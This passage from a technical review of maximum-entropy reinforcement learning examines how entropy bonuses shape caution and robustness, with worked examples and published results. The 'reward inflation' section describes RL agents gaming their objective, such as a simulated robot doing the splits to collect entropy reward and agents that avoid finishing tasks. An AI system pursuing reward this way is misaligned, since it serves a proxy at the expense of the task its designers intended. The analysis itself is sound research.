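Fox and colleagues explain the preference by information cost. Near the cliff, an agent has to rule out the downward move to avoid falling, so its policy has to be far from uniform. Further away, it can safely act almost at random.

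In the cliff task, the agent crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall, which also sent it back to the start. Every agent made a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning, which ignores these random moves when it estimates values, moved along the edge and sometimes fell. Expected SARSA, which accounts for them, soon learned to keep away, and G-learning kept away even more reliably. G-learning's caution is meant to be temporary, because the algorithm lowers the temperature as it gathers data. The temperature fell slowly on this task, and after 250,000 steps it was still 4, four times the penalty for a step. With enough further training, it would approach zero and the agent would return to the shortest path.

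The pull away from the edge is also limited. By giving up one move in four, the agent loses α ln(4/3), or 0.29α, per step, whether the penalty for a fall is 30 or 30 million. The softmax agent plans as if it will almost never make the worst moves, so making them worse hardly changes its plans. An agent that expects to slip at a fixed rate will accept a longer detour as the penalty for a fall grows. This fixed-rate caution is appropriate if the real danger is a gust of wind or a faulty motor, whose frequency doesn't depend on the agent's values.

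### Putting off the end of the task

The entropy bonus for taking longer can outweigh the task reward. In the cliff example, each inland step gives the agent an entropy bonus of α ln 4 and a task reward of −1. When α is above 0.72, the sum is positive, so an agent that could turn back would get a higher return by never reaching the goal.

Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation and demonstrate it on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode ends. With α fixed at 0.2, acting at random earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, which outweighs that loss. SAC made hardly any progress in nine runs. It succeeded when they removed the entropy bonus from the return and kept it only in the choice of the current action. It also succeeded with the bonus left in the return when reaching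 the right end no longer ended the episode, which suggests that the original failure was due to the episode ending there.

The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forwards and loses 100 points if it falls. SAC learned to do the splits and stay there until the time limit of 1,600 steps, collecting entropy reward. SAC automatically lowers the temperature during training, but the robot was still unlearning this behavior long after the entropy reward had become very small. Conversely, when the entropy of a continuous action is negative, the agent gains by ending the episode early.

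Choe and Kim found that the usable range of temperatures can be narrow. Their agent had to cross an empty grid, which takes at least ten steps. When they simply added the entropy to the reward and compared temperatures of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, the agent behaved almost deterministically at low temperatures and wandered indefinitely at high ones. The agent was less sensitive to temperature when they discounted entropy separately, with a lower discount factor than for task reward.

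### Safety limits and the number of viable actions

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study how the entropy term steers agents away from danger, as a way of making them safe. They fix a set of failure states, such as a robot lying on the ground. An action is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. If a policy uses only viable actions, its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. It therefore gets less entropy reward close to failure, where few actions are viable. The same effect occurs more weakly one step further back, because some actions there lead to these constrained states.

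They use the expected discounted sum of future entropy, S, as a measure of robustness. By this measure, robustness never falls as the temperature rises. If G is the expected return, and policies 1 and 2 are optimal at temperatures α and β, with α below β, then

G₁ + αS₁ ≥ G₂ + αS₂ and G₂ + βS₂ ≥ G₁ + βS₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (β − α)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least as large as S₁. This proves only that giving entropy more weight never lowers the policy's entropy. It doesn't show whether a policy with more entropy withstands disturbances better, a question Massiani and colleagues leave to experiments.

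The first example is a grid in which a fence removes every move into the cliff. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely route to the target runs further from the cliff. If the agent maximises entropy alone and starts on the left, its most likely route goes to the top-left corner, away from both the cliff and the target.

Real tasks rarely come with a constraint that blocks unviable actions, and the designer may not know which actions are viable. The practical substitute is a penalty p for entering a failure state. Without an entropy term, a large enough penalty gives exactly the same optimal policies as the constraint. With an entropy term, no finite penalty does, because a softmax policy gives every action some probability. However, Massiani and colleagues prove that for any temperature and any small δ, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unviable action at or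 below δ and brings the policy as close as desired to the constrained one. Above some finite penalty, an agent that always takes its most probable action is completely safe.

The penalty needed to deter failure rises with the temperature α, so a high enough temperature will outweigh any fixed penalty. In the unfenced grid, an agent that enters the cliff stays there for good, with four moves that do nothing. Choosing among them at random still earns an entropy bonus, and the penalty has to offset its total discounted value of α ln 4/0.05, or about 28α, at the grid's discount factor of 0.95. If failure comes 50 steps after the last chance to avoid it, discounting also makes the penalty 13 times smaller in that decision.

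The main experiments used SAC at ten fixed temperatures, with 25 training runs at each. In the first task, a pendulum starts upright, and the agent earns more reward the closer the pendulum leans to 40°, where the motor is too weak to hold it. Tipping past 90° counts as a failure and carries a penalty of 90. The second task is Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forwards and staying upright. The paper gives Hopper's failure penalty as 500 in one place and 300 in another. The agents trained without external noise. In the tests, they took their most probable action, and the researchers added random noise to it at every step. The table shows the share of 100 test episodes without a failure, averaged over the 25 runs, for noise of up to half the largest permitted action and for noise of up to the full amount.

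| Temperature | Pendulum, half | Pendulum, full | Hopper, half | Hopper, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum results are strong. They also show the mechanism, since agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright, further from the angle at which they would lose control. The Hopper results show the same trend but vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 30 to 40 percentage points in many cases. At a temperature of 1.0, the robot failed in 11% of episodes even without noise.

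This reduced the agents' reward. The pendulum stayed further from its target angle, and the robot hopped more slowly. At high temperatures, some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for being upright. Standing still counts as a success in the test, so these runs account for part of the improvement on Hopper.

These agents survived the noise because training had taught them to stay in states where most actions are safe. They acted deterministically when tested, so sampling a second choice played no part. This benefit of the entropy term remains under greedy execution, unlike the protection that random choice gives against silent failures. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature towards the end of training if robustness matters. They didn't test an action that stops working altogether, or an agent trained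 with added noise but no entropy term, which would be the obvious alternative.

### When success needs exact actions

The formula for the value of a state counts bad actions as well as good ones. At α = 0.1, a state with 10,000 actions worth nothing has a value of 0.1 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.92. The agent would choose it over a state with a single action worth 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues built an example in which this ruins the policy. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if it picks a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it picks. The best plan is to go to the good state and pick a number near zero.

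With continuous actions, the width of a range of numbers replaces the count of actions. At a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the first choice has these soft values:

good state: 0.99 × ln(0.2 · e¹ + 1.8 · e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.603

bad state: 0.99 × ln(2 · e⁻¹) ≈ −0.304

The agent prefers the bad state because all of its actions are equally useless, so it can choose completely at random there. An exact softmax policy would go to the bad state 57% of the time. SAC did worse because its Gaussian policy put its single peak in the middle of the wrong half. It also lost more entropy in the good state than necessary, because it learned a spread of only 0.027 to avoid the −20. With the learned policies, the good state's value was about −1.70 and the bad state's about −0.49. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

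A lower temperature would have helped SAC, but more data would not, since it had already converged on the policy that its objective favours. The bad state offers a range of actions ten times as wide as the useful range in the good state, and its outcome is 2 points worse, so the agent prefers the bad state only if α ln 10 is more than 2, or α is above 0.87. Zhang and colleagues point out that at any temperature, the agent will still prefer the bad state for some reward below 1. At α = 0.1, however, that reward must be above 0.77, so the agent loses less than 0.23 by going there.

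Their "entropy bifurcation extension" turns the example into a general construction. It starts from any decision problem with continuous actions and any state s in it. Between s and each state that can follow it, the designer inserts a new state with two ranges of actions. Actions in one range lead on to the original next state, and actions in the other lead to a dead end with a chosen reward. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the two outcomes and w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the ranges, the new state is worth

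V = α ln(w₁ · exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ · exp(Q₂/α))

The designer can give V any value by adjusting the widths and the reward at the dead end, and so can make the maximum-entropy policy at s prefer any action. A small extra reward on the first range makes up for the delay, so the ordinary optimal policy stays the same. If the designer applies this construction to every state, the maximum-entropy policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original problem, while the best policy still earns as much as before.

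The theorem is consistent with the earlier limit on the return that a softmax policy gives up, α ln|A|/(1 − γ), because that limit applies only to a finite number of actions. The construction uses continuous ranges, and one range can be any number of times wider than the other. The theorem shows that maximum-entropy RL has no general guarantee of a good return in such problems, but it doesn't show how often real tasks look like this.

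For evidence on that, Zhang and colleagues compared algorithms on six simulated control tasks with five random seeds. SAC earned less than PPO on three of them:

- steering a fast-moving vehicle along a curved track,
- flying a quadrotor along a path by setting the speeds of its four rotors,
- walking with a four-legged robot that has eight joints.

SAC outperformed PPO at Hopper, swinging up a two-part arm, and getting around a wall that blocks the direct path to a goal. On the last two tasks, PPO settled early on a poor solution and stopped exploring. When the researchers simplified the quadrotor so that the agent set only total thrust and pitch, SAC learned to fly it.

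PPO and SAC differ in many ways besides the entropy term, so this comparison doesn't show whether that term caused the difference. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained an ordinary value estimate, without the entropy reward, on the same data as SAC's soft estimate. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, the ordinary estimate had a small peak at the correct response, which was to brake and steer back. The soft estimate was high over a wide region, and SAC chose an action from the middle of it that took the vehicle further off course. The researchers then built a variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that uses the ordinary estimate in any state where the two disagree strongly. They made the same change to soft Q-learning. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations after the ±.

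| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,082 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 266 | −4,500 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The change helped both algorithms on both difficult tasks and made little difference on Hopper, as the explanation predicts. The vehicle result for SAC is only suggestive, given five seeds and such large spreads, but the quadrotor result is clearer. Adjusting one temperature for all states helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues don't offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two estimates across all possible actions is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

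### Which features of the task decide

In both the cliff and toy examples, the agent accepts a less valuable course when the loss in value is smaller than α times the total gain in ln k, where k is the number of acceptable actions (or their width) at each step. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on which situations in the task offer more acceptable actions.

On the cliff, the agent has fewer options in dangerous states, so seeking options leads it away from danger. In the toy example, however, the agent has the most options after it has already failed. This is common, because once a crash is unavoidable, all actions are about equally bad and the softmax policy chooses evenly among them. The effect of the entropy term therefore depends heavily on what happens after a failure. In the pendulum and Hopper experiments of Massiani and colleagues, a failure ended the episode, and the loss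 of further entropy reward acted as an additional penalty that grew with the temperature. A vehicle that drifts off its track can keep driving and so keep collecting entropy reward.

The size of the penalty for failure also matters. If the bad state in the toy example carried a penalty of 1.4 instead of 1, the good state would have the higher soft value even at a temperature of 1. This is why penalties are essential to the results of Massiani and colleagues. But a penalty only helps if it is still large enough, after discounting, to affect the decision that led to the failure.

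Long stretches of precise control make the problem worse because the lost entropy adds up. Suppose only a tenth of the range of actions works at each step. At α = 0.2, the temperature in the control experiments, the agent loses 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46 in entropy bonus per step compared with a course where every action works. Five such steps would outweigh a difference of 2 in reward. If each of a quadrotor's four rotors had to stay within a tenth of its range, the agent would lose 1.84 in a single step.

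The same task can produce either outcome, depending on the temperature. In the fenced grid, the agent goes around the cliff to the target at a moderate temperature, but goes to a corner when it maximizes entropy alone. In Hopper, the agent likewise went from a sturdier gait to standing still as the temperature rose.

The original argument for robustness is also weakest for tasks that need exact actions. If only one narrow range of actions works, the policy has no good second choice to keep, and an agent whose action is blocked will fail whatever its policy. It could only have avoided this by taking a different route earlier, one where more actions work, if such a route existed.

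## What the robustness theorems guarantee

Several papers prove that maximum-entropy RL protects an agent against a class of changes to its task. No policy does well after every possible change, so each theorem has to specify which changes it covers and how much return the agent will still get after them.

### A game against an adversary

Robust reinforcement learning treats the choice of a policy as a game. The designer picks a policy π. An imaginary adversary then looks at the policy and picks new rewards r̃ or new dynamics p̃, the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It must take them from a fixed collection, the robust set, and it picks those that give the policy the lowest return. The designer therefore looks for the policy with the best worst case:

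max over π of [ min over (r̃, p̃) in the robust set of E Σₜ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The adversary is only a way to state a guarantee, which holds whether or not anyone is trying to harm the policy. If a policy earns at least 5 under the worst member of the set, it earns at least 5 under every other member, but the theorem gives no guarantee outside the set.

Randomising can help in such a game because the adversary knows the policy's probabilities but not which action the agent will draw. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to anyone who knows this, while a player who chooses each move with equal probability can't be exploited.

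### Changed rewards

The simplest theorem is in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019). An adversary picks any probability distribution q over the actions and changes each reward from r(a) to r(a) − ln q(a). This adds −Σ π(a) ln q(a) to the expected reward of a policy π. The added term is smallest when q equals π, where it is the entropy of π. So the worst-case expected reward is the original expected reward plus the entropy, which is the maximum-entropy objective at a temperature of 1.

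With a finite list of actions, −ln q(a) is never negative, so this adversary, unusually, can't lower any reward. If there are two or more actions, it has to raise at least one reward, because q(a) can't be 1 for every action.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, restated the theorem with a limit ε on the adversary's changes, but they did not carry ε into the guaranteed return. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep both the temperature and this budget in the formulas. For a single state, their robust set contains every reward r̃ that satisfies

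α ln[ (1/|A|) Σₐ exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α) ] ≤ ε

The left side is a kind of average of the falls in reward that gives extra weight to the largest. When there are several states, the constraint applies to its average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in one state and small ones in another. The guaranteed return is

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − ε + α(H(π) − ln|A|)

The last term is zero for a uniform policy and negative for any other. Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their theorem with two actions, worth 2 and 1. Ashlag and colleagues' formula gives three different guarantees at α = 1 and ε = 0.

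| Policy | Expected original reward | Entropy | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Softmax (73% and 27%) | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 1.50 | 0.69 | 1.50 |

The softmax policy has the best guarantee because it maximises the sum of expected reward and entropy. A budget of 0.5 would lower all three figures by 0.5, so their order would not change.

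The worst-case reward explains where these figures come from. To lower the policy's average reward as much as the constraint allows, the adversary makes exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α) proportional to π(a). The fall in each reward is then α ln π(a) + c for some constant c. Putting this into the constraint and using the whole budget gives c = ε + α ln|A|, so

r̃(a) = r(a) − α ln π(a) − α ln|A| − ε

The average of this reward under π equals the guaranteed return. Ashlag and colleagues omit the term α ln|A| from the worst-case reward in their table of results. Without it, both actions in the two-action case would be worth 2.31, more than the softmax policy earned before the adversary intervened, so this can't be the worst case. With the term included, both are worth 1.62.

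After the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, the agent can no longer gain by moving probability between the two actions. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) call this indifference in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* and show that it marks the equilibrium of the game. They extend the analysis to Tsallis entropies, whose robust sets have a different shape.

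The softmax policy's advantage here depends on an adversary that can raise rewards. Against the policy that always takes the first action, the adversary can make the second action's reward very large without helping the agent, which never takes that action. The constraint then lets the adversary lower the first reward by up to ln 2, or 0.69. Losing an action doesn't raise any rewards, so a fairer test allows the adversary only to lower them. In that test, with ε = 0.5, the softmax policy is guaranteed at least 1.12 and the deterministic policy at least 1.17. With ε = 2, the softmax policy has the better guarantee, at −0.38 compared with −0.62.

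### Does a higher temperature enlarge the robust set?

The papers appear to disagree about how temperature affects the set of rewards that the theorem covers. Eysenbach and Levine find, to their surprise, that a higher temperature shrinks this set, while Brekelmans and colleagues find the opposite. Brekelmans and colleagues also object that Eysenbach and Levine's plots suggest maximum-entropy RL is not robust to its own training reward.

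The difference comes from the term α ln|A|. Without it, the adversary has to raise rewards by at least α ln|A| on average, an increase that grows with the temperature. Brekelmans and colleagues remove this required increase by penalising the policy's distance from a uniform policy instead of rewarding its entropy, so the original reward is in the set even at ε = 0.

Under this convention, the robust set grows with the temperature α. With two actions and ε = 0.5, the adversary can lower one reward, leaving the other unchanged, by up to 0.50 as α approaches zero, 0.83 at α = 1, and 1.00 as α grows without limit. The best guaranteed return falls as the temperature rises, because the larger set includes worse rewards. With two actions and ε = 0, it is 2.00 near α = 0, 1.62 at α = 1, and close to 1.50 at very high temperatures. Eysenbach and Levine remark that a policy robust to everything may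 have to do nothing.

### Changed dynamics

A blocked road changes where an action leads, so it seems to call for a theorem about dynamics. The one proved by Eysenbach and Levine covers episodes of T steps in which every reward is positive. For a finite number of states and actions, they measure a change in dynamics by

D = Σₜ ln Σ over a and s′ of [ p(s′|sₜ, a) / p̃(s′|sₜ, a) ]

and the robust set contains the dynamics p̃ for which D averages at most ε over the policy's runs. D is large when the new dynamics make a formerly likely transition rare.

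To get a guarantee for the reward r, the designer must train the agent on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H(s′|s, a)

The logarithm penalises very low rewards heavily. The second term is the entropy of the next state, which raises the reward where the environment is already unpredictable. If the environment is equally random everywhere, the designer can ignore this term. Otherwise, computing it requires a good model of the dynamics, which Eysenbach and Levine list among the limitations of their analysis.

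They therefore warn that maximum-entropy RL is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". An agent trained on r in the usual way does have a robustness guarantee, but for a different reward, r′. If the dynamics are deterministic, r = (1/T) ln r′, so r′ = exp(T·r). Over ten steps (T = 10), an agent trained on rewards of 1.00 and 0.95 has a guarantee for rewards of about 22,026 and 13,360.

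The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward. It takes the logarithm of the return and rewrites the average over runs under p̃ as a weighted average over runs under p. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the weights become separate terms ln p̃ − ln p, one for each step. These act like changes to the reward, so the argument for rewards applies. The result is a lower bound on the worst-case return:

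T · exp(J(π; p, r̄))

where J is the maximum-entropy objective at a temperature of 1 under the original dynamics.

As printed, this bound is too high. Take one state, one step and two actions that each earn 1. The pessimistic reward is 0, and an even choice between the actions has an entropy of ln 2, so the bound is exp(ln 2) = 2. But the agent earns exactly 1, or 1.69 if its entropy counts as well. The proof replaces the constraint with a penalty and drops the constant ε on the way. Restoring it gives a valid bound:

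worst-case return ≥ T · exp(J(π; p, r̄) − ε)

Even then the bound can be very weak. Suppose an episode has ten steps with four actions each, deterministic dynamics and the same reward for every action. The unchanged dynamics have D = 10 ln 4, so the set includes them only if the budget is at least that large. With the smallest such budget, the bound for a policy with an entropy of ln 2 at each step is the true return divided by 2¹⁰, or about a thousandth of it. For a deterministic policy, the bound is about a millionth of the true return, although both policies earn the same return in the original task.

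Eysenbach and Levine also show that the budget in their theorem is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, and they recommend a higher temperature to enlarge the robust set. In the corrected bound, a larger budget also reduces the guaranteed return.

The set leaves out some ordinary disturbances too. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. They find that the adversary can shift the next state by a constant only if it also increases the noise. If the noise is unchanged, D is infinite. A steady side wind on a robot would therefore fall outside the set unless it also made the robot's movements less predictable. They acknowledge that their set differs from the sets commonly used in robust control, and that maximum-entropy RL may not be robust to the disturbances in those sets.

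Ashlag and colleagues prove similar results for state entropy. Their guarantee for changed rewards has the same form, but replaces the entropy of the action choices with the entropy of the visited states, and |A| with the number of states. The adversary then responds to how often the agent visits each state rather than to its action probabilities within a state. They also prove a lower bound for changed dynamics. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature leaves the robust set unchanged but weakens this bound. They don't claim the bound is tight, and they note that policy entropy often helps in their experiments.

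A better proof cannot make these bounds exact. Ashlag and colleagues consider any regulariser, a term Ω added to the return, that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics. For an exact result, the return plus Ω would have to equal the worst-case return over some set of changed dynamics, whatever the rewards. If every action in every state earns the same reward, the return is the same under all dynamics, so Ω must be zero. Because Ω does not depend on the rewards, it must then be zero for all other rewards too. An exact guarantee for changed dynamics therefore needs a term that depends on the rewards, and neither policy entropy nor state entropy does.

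### Whether a blocked action lies in the robust set

We can apply the theorems to the case Li and colleagues had in mind, in which an action suddenly becomes unavailable. We derived the answer below from the theorems; it is not a published result.

A blocked action can be modeled as one whose reward falls without limit. In a single state, the constraint on rewards prevents any one reward from falling by more than ε + α ln|A|, even if the adversary raises all the others. With two actions, α = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 1.19, or 0.83 if the other reward stays the same. An unlimited fall therefore breaks the constraint for any finite budget. The same holds for Tsallis entropy and any other entropy with a finite maximum.

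A milder model suits a silent failure, where the agent gets one attempt and earns nothing if it fails. In the running example with ten actions and α = 0.1, the reward for a₁ falls from 1.00 to 0 and the other rewards stay the same. This change is in the robust set if ε is at least 0.77.

| Policy | Guaranteed reward at ε = 0.77 | Actual reward when a₁ earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
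| Softmax | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The softmax policy has an advantage here because it takes a₂ 38% of the time. But the theorem guarantees only a small part of that advantage, since a budget of 0.77 also allows changes that do more harm.

The other way to model a blocked action is to change the dynamics. Suppose a₁ always led to a certain state and now never does. Then p is 1 and p̃ is 0, so their ratio is infinite and the change lies outside the set for any finite budget. The theorem does cover an action that still works occasionally. The table shows how the corrected bound shrinks, assuming that a₁ is one of ten actions, the original dynamics are deterministic, the agent encounters the faulty action at one step, and the budget is just large enough to include the change.

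| Chance that a₁ still works | Bound, relative to no change |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0 | none |

The guarantee weakens as the action gets closer to being completely unavailable, and disappears when it is. The state-entropy bound also gives no guarantee if blocking the action makes a state the agent used to visit unreachable.

The theorems also don't show how well an agent does when it knows an action is blocked and rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions, because they evaluate only the original trained policy. A stochastic policy may still cope well with a block that doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, but the evidence has to come from experiments, some of which are in the same papers.

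### Rare disasters

All these guarantees concern average return, and a policy with a good average can still produce occasional disasters. A common measure of that risk is the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst 5% of runs, or some other chosen share. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for every temperature, there are decision problems in which the entropy-regularised policy does worse on this measure than the ordinary optimal policy, by as large a margin as one likes.

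Their construction has a safe action and a gamble with almost the same average return. Suppose the safe action always earns 1, while the gamble loses 99 with probability 10% and otherwise earns 12.1, for an average of 0.99. The ordinary optimal policy always takes the safe action. At temperature α = 0.1, the softmax policy takes the gamble 47.5% of the time, because the averages differ by only a tenth of the temperature. Compared with the ordinary policy, its average return is only about 0.005 lower, but its average over the worst 5% of runs is −94 instead of 1.

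The theorem proves that entropy can increase risk, but not that it usually does. If the gamble's average were 1.01, the ordinary optimal policy would take it every time and the softmax policy only about half the time. Over the worst 10% of runs, the ordinary policy would average −99 and the softmax policy about −51. Neither objective accounts for the spread of outcomes, so either policy can be the riskier one.

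### When something else replaces the chosen action

Another group of robustness problems is closer to a silent failure. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists noise, limited power and outright failure in actuators as reasons a robot may carry out a different action from the one it chose. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) define two problems of this kind in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the adversary's strength.

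- Probabilistic: with probability ρ, the adversary's action replaces the agent's. Tessler and colleagues compare this to a sudden push.
- Noisy: the environment carries out (1 − ρ)a + ρb, a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b. They compare this to a constant force, such as the effect of a heavier body.

Later work has built on both. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) gives an algorithm for the probabilistic problem that needs nearly the minimum possible amount of data. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) studies a variant of the noisy problem in which the adversary adds a disturbance of limited size.

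Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. At each step, the agent's action takes effect with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise the adversary's does. Neither this probability nor the adversary's action depends on which action the agent draws, so the agent does best by taking its most valuable one. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, the adversary substitutes a bad action whenever it acts, so always choosing a₁ earns 0.90, while the softmax policy earns 0.88. In longer problems, the best policy is still deterministic, but it avoids states where a single wrong action would be disastrous, as the agent that plans for its own slips does beside the cliff.

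In the noisy problem, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose a robot steers between −1 and 1 to pass a pillar at 0, and its reward is its distance from the pillar. With ρ = 0.1, a robot that always steers to 1 ends up at 0.8, because the adversary pulls it towards −1. A robot that picks 1 or −1 with equal probability gets an average reward of 0.9, because any pull that lowers the reward on one side raises it equally on the other. This works only if the disturbance can't depend on which action the robot draws. It also requires a policy with two peaks, and the single Gaussian in SAC has only one.

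The probabilistic problem still differs from a jammed motor because it gives every action the same chance of working, so an agent that repeats a₁ will eventually succeed. A jam blocks the same action every time. Suppose an adversary jams one action in the running example without telling the agent, which has a single attempt and earns nothing if it chooses the jammed action. Always taking a₁ guarantees an expected reward of only 0, while the softmax policy at α = 0.1 guarantees 0.36. The best policy takes a₁ 48.7% of the time and a₂ 51.3%, which guarantees 0.49. It gives the slightly worse action the higher probability, which a softmax over these values can't do at any temperature.

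A second theorem in Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper covers an agent that repeats a task until it succeeds, without knowing which course of action will work. Suppose course i is the right one with probability p(i), and the agent chooses it with probability π(i) on each attempt, independently of earlier attempts. The expected number of attempts is then Σ p(i)/π(i), which is smallest when π(i) is proportional to the square root of p(i). This is a softmax policy at α = 1 if the reward for course i is ½ ln p(i).

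Suppose a biscuit is in the left jar with probability 80% and in the right jar with probability 20%. The best memoryless policy looks left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that always looks left never finds the biscuit if it is on the right. But an agent that remembers its last attempt can look left first and then right, without randomizing, and needs 1.2 attempts on average.

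## Experiments with obstacles, disturbances and noise

The robustness theorems give no guarantee when an action stops working completely, so evidence for that case has to come from experiments. Most of these experiments put an obstacle further along the agent's path. Others move the target, disturb the agent's actions or add noise to its observations. Hardly any involve an announced block, the case that Li and colleagues had in mind.

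### A wall in front of the puck

In their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine used SAC with a temperature of 0.01 to train a simulated robot arm to push a puck across a table to a goal. After training, they placed a diagonal wall about halfway along the direct route. The wall was about 13 cm long and made of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, laid corner to corner. They tested the agent on 100 episodes of 100 steps, all from the same starting position.

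The agent pushed the puck along many different routes, some of which missed the wall, so it often reached the goal. An agent trained with almost no entropy bonus used the same route every time and nearly always hit the wall. In the main text, Eysenbach and Levine say they trained this second agent with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, but in the appendix they say they used the same SAC code with the temperature lowered to 0.00001. The appendix version would be the better comparison, because only the temperature differs.

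Neither agent had met a wall in training. The agent with the bonus got past when the route it took happened to be open, so its success depended on how widely its routes spread compared with the length of the wall. If the puck's sideways position at the wall is normally distributed around the wall's centre, and we ignore the puck's width, the puck misses the wall 0.15% of the time with a standard deviation of 2 cm, 11% with 4 cm and 29% with 6 cm. A moderate change in temperature could therefore greatly increase how often the agent gets past.

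Eysenbach and Levine also tested whether adding noise to an ordinary policy would work as well. In this task, a point crosses a plane in 48 steps and loses 10 reward for each step in a penalty region. The maximum-entropy policy varied little while it passed these regions and more in the second half, where it had more room. When the researchers added an L-shaped wall after training, this policy often went round it, while the ordinary policy always hit it. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the ordinary policy's actions also let it get round the wall, but only by entering the penalty regions.

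Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a forbidden action. The maximum-entropy policy avoided the penalized regions because it had learned about the penalty during training, and none of the experiments tested a prohibition introduced after training.

### Varying the route instead of the action

Ashlag and colleagues argue that policy entropy, the randomness of the agent's choice in each state, typically produces small variations around one main path. A large obstacle across that path can make the agent fail "catastrophically". They propose rewarding state entropy, so that the agent spreads its visits over more of its surroundings.

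Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal, A and B, each ten steps long. One policy picks a route at random on the first step and then follows it exactly, so its choices have a total entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Another policy always takes route A, but at every step it chooses at random between two moves that have the same effect, so its total entropy is 10 ln 2, or 6.93. An obstacle across route A stops the first policy half the time and the second policy every time, even though the second has ten times as much entropy.

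An exact maximum-entropy policy would use both routes equally if they earned the same reward and allowed the same freedom. But if the first route offers two interchangeable moves at each of ten steps and the second offers only one, there are 1,024 ways to follow the first route and one way to follow the second. Without discounting, the policy then takes the second route with probability 1/1,025, whatever the temperature. Interchangeable moves don't increase state entropy, because they lead to the same states.

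The new objective is

J(π) = expected return + α H(d)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s. The policy's probabilities don't directly reveal d, so Ashlag and colleagues estimate its entropy from the states the agent visits. They compare each visited state with the others in the same group of runs and add a reward that grows with

log(1 + distance to the k-th nearest visited state)

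A state far from the others earns more than one in a crowd, so the agent gains by going where it has seldom been.

They first tested this in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent started in the top left corner of an empty 8 × 8 grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner. It could step forwards, turn left or turn right. They trained three versions of the agent with A2C, a policy-gradient method. One had no entropy term, one used policy entropy, and one used state entropy with some policy entropy added to keep training stable. For each entropy term, they used the highest temperature that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. They trained each version with 25 random seeds and tested every policy on 200 episodes.

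| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A wall six cells long in a random column | State entropy did clearly better than policy entropy or no entropy term |
| Seven single-cell blocks in random places | Both kinds of entropy beat no entropy term, with policy entropy slightly ahead |
| Goal moved to a random cell | Policy entropy beat no entropy term, and state entropy did better still |

The second row covers small, uniformly scattered changes. A fixed shortest path across 64 open cells has 13 cells between start and goal, and seven random blocks miss all of them only about 17% of the time, which probably explains why the agent with no entropy term did badly. A small sidestep usually gets the agent past a single block, and random actions provide sidesteps, but they are much less likely to take the agent to the end of a long wall.

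The third row measures how well the agent finds a reward that has moved without its knowledge, rather than how it copes with a closed route. An agent that covers more of the grid is more likely to come across the reward. State entropy helped most when the new goal was far from the old one.

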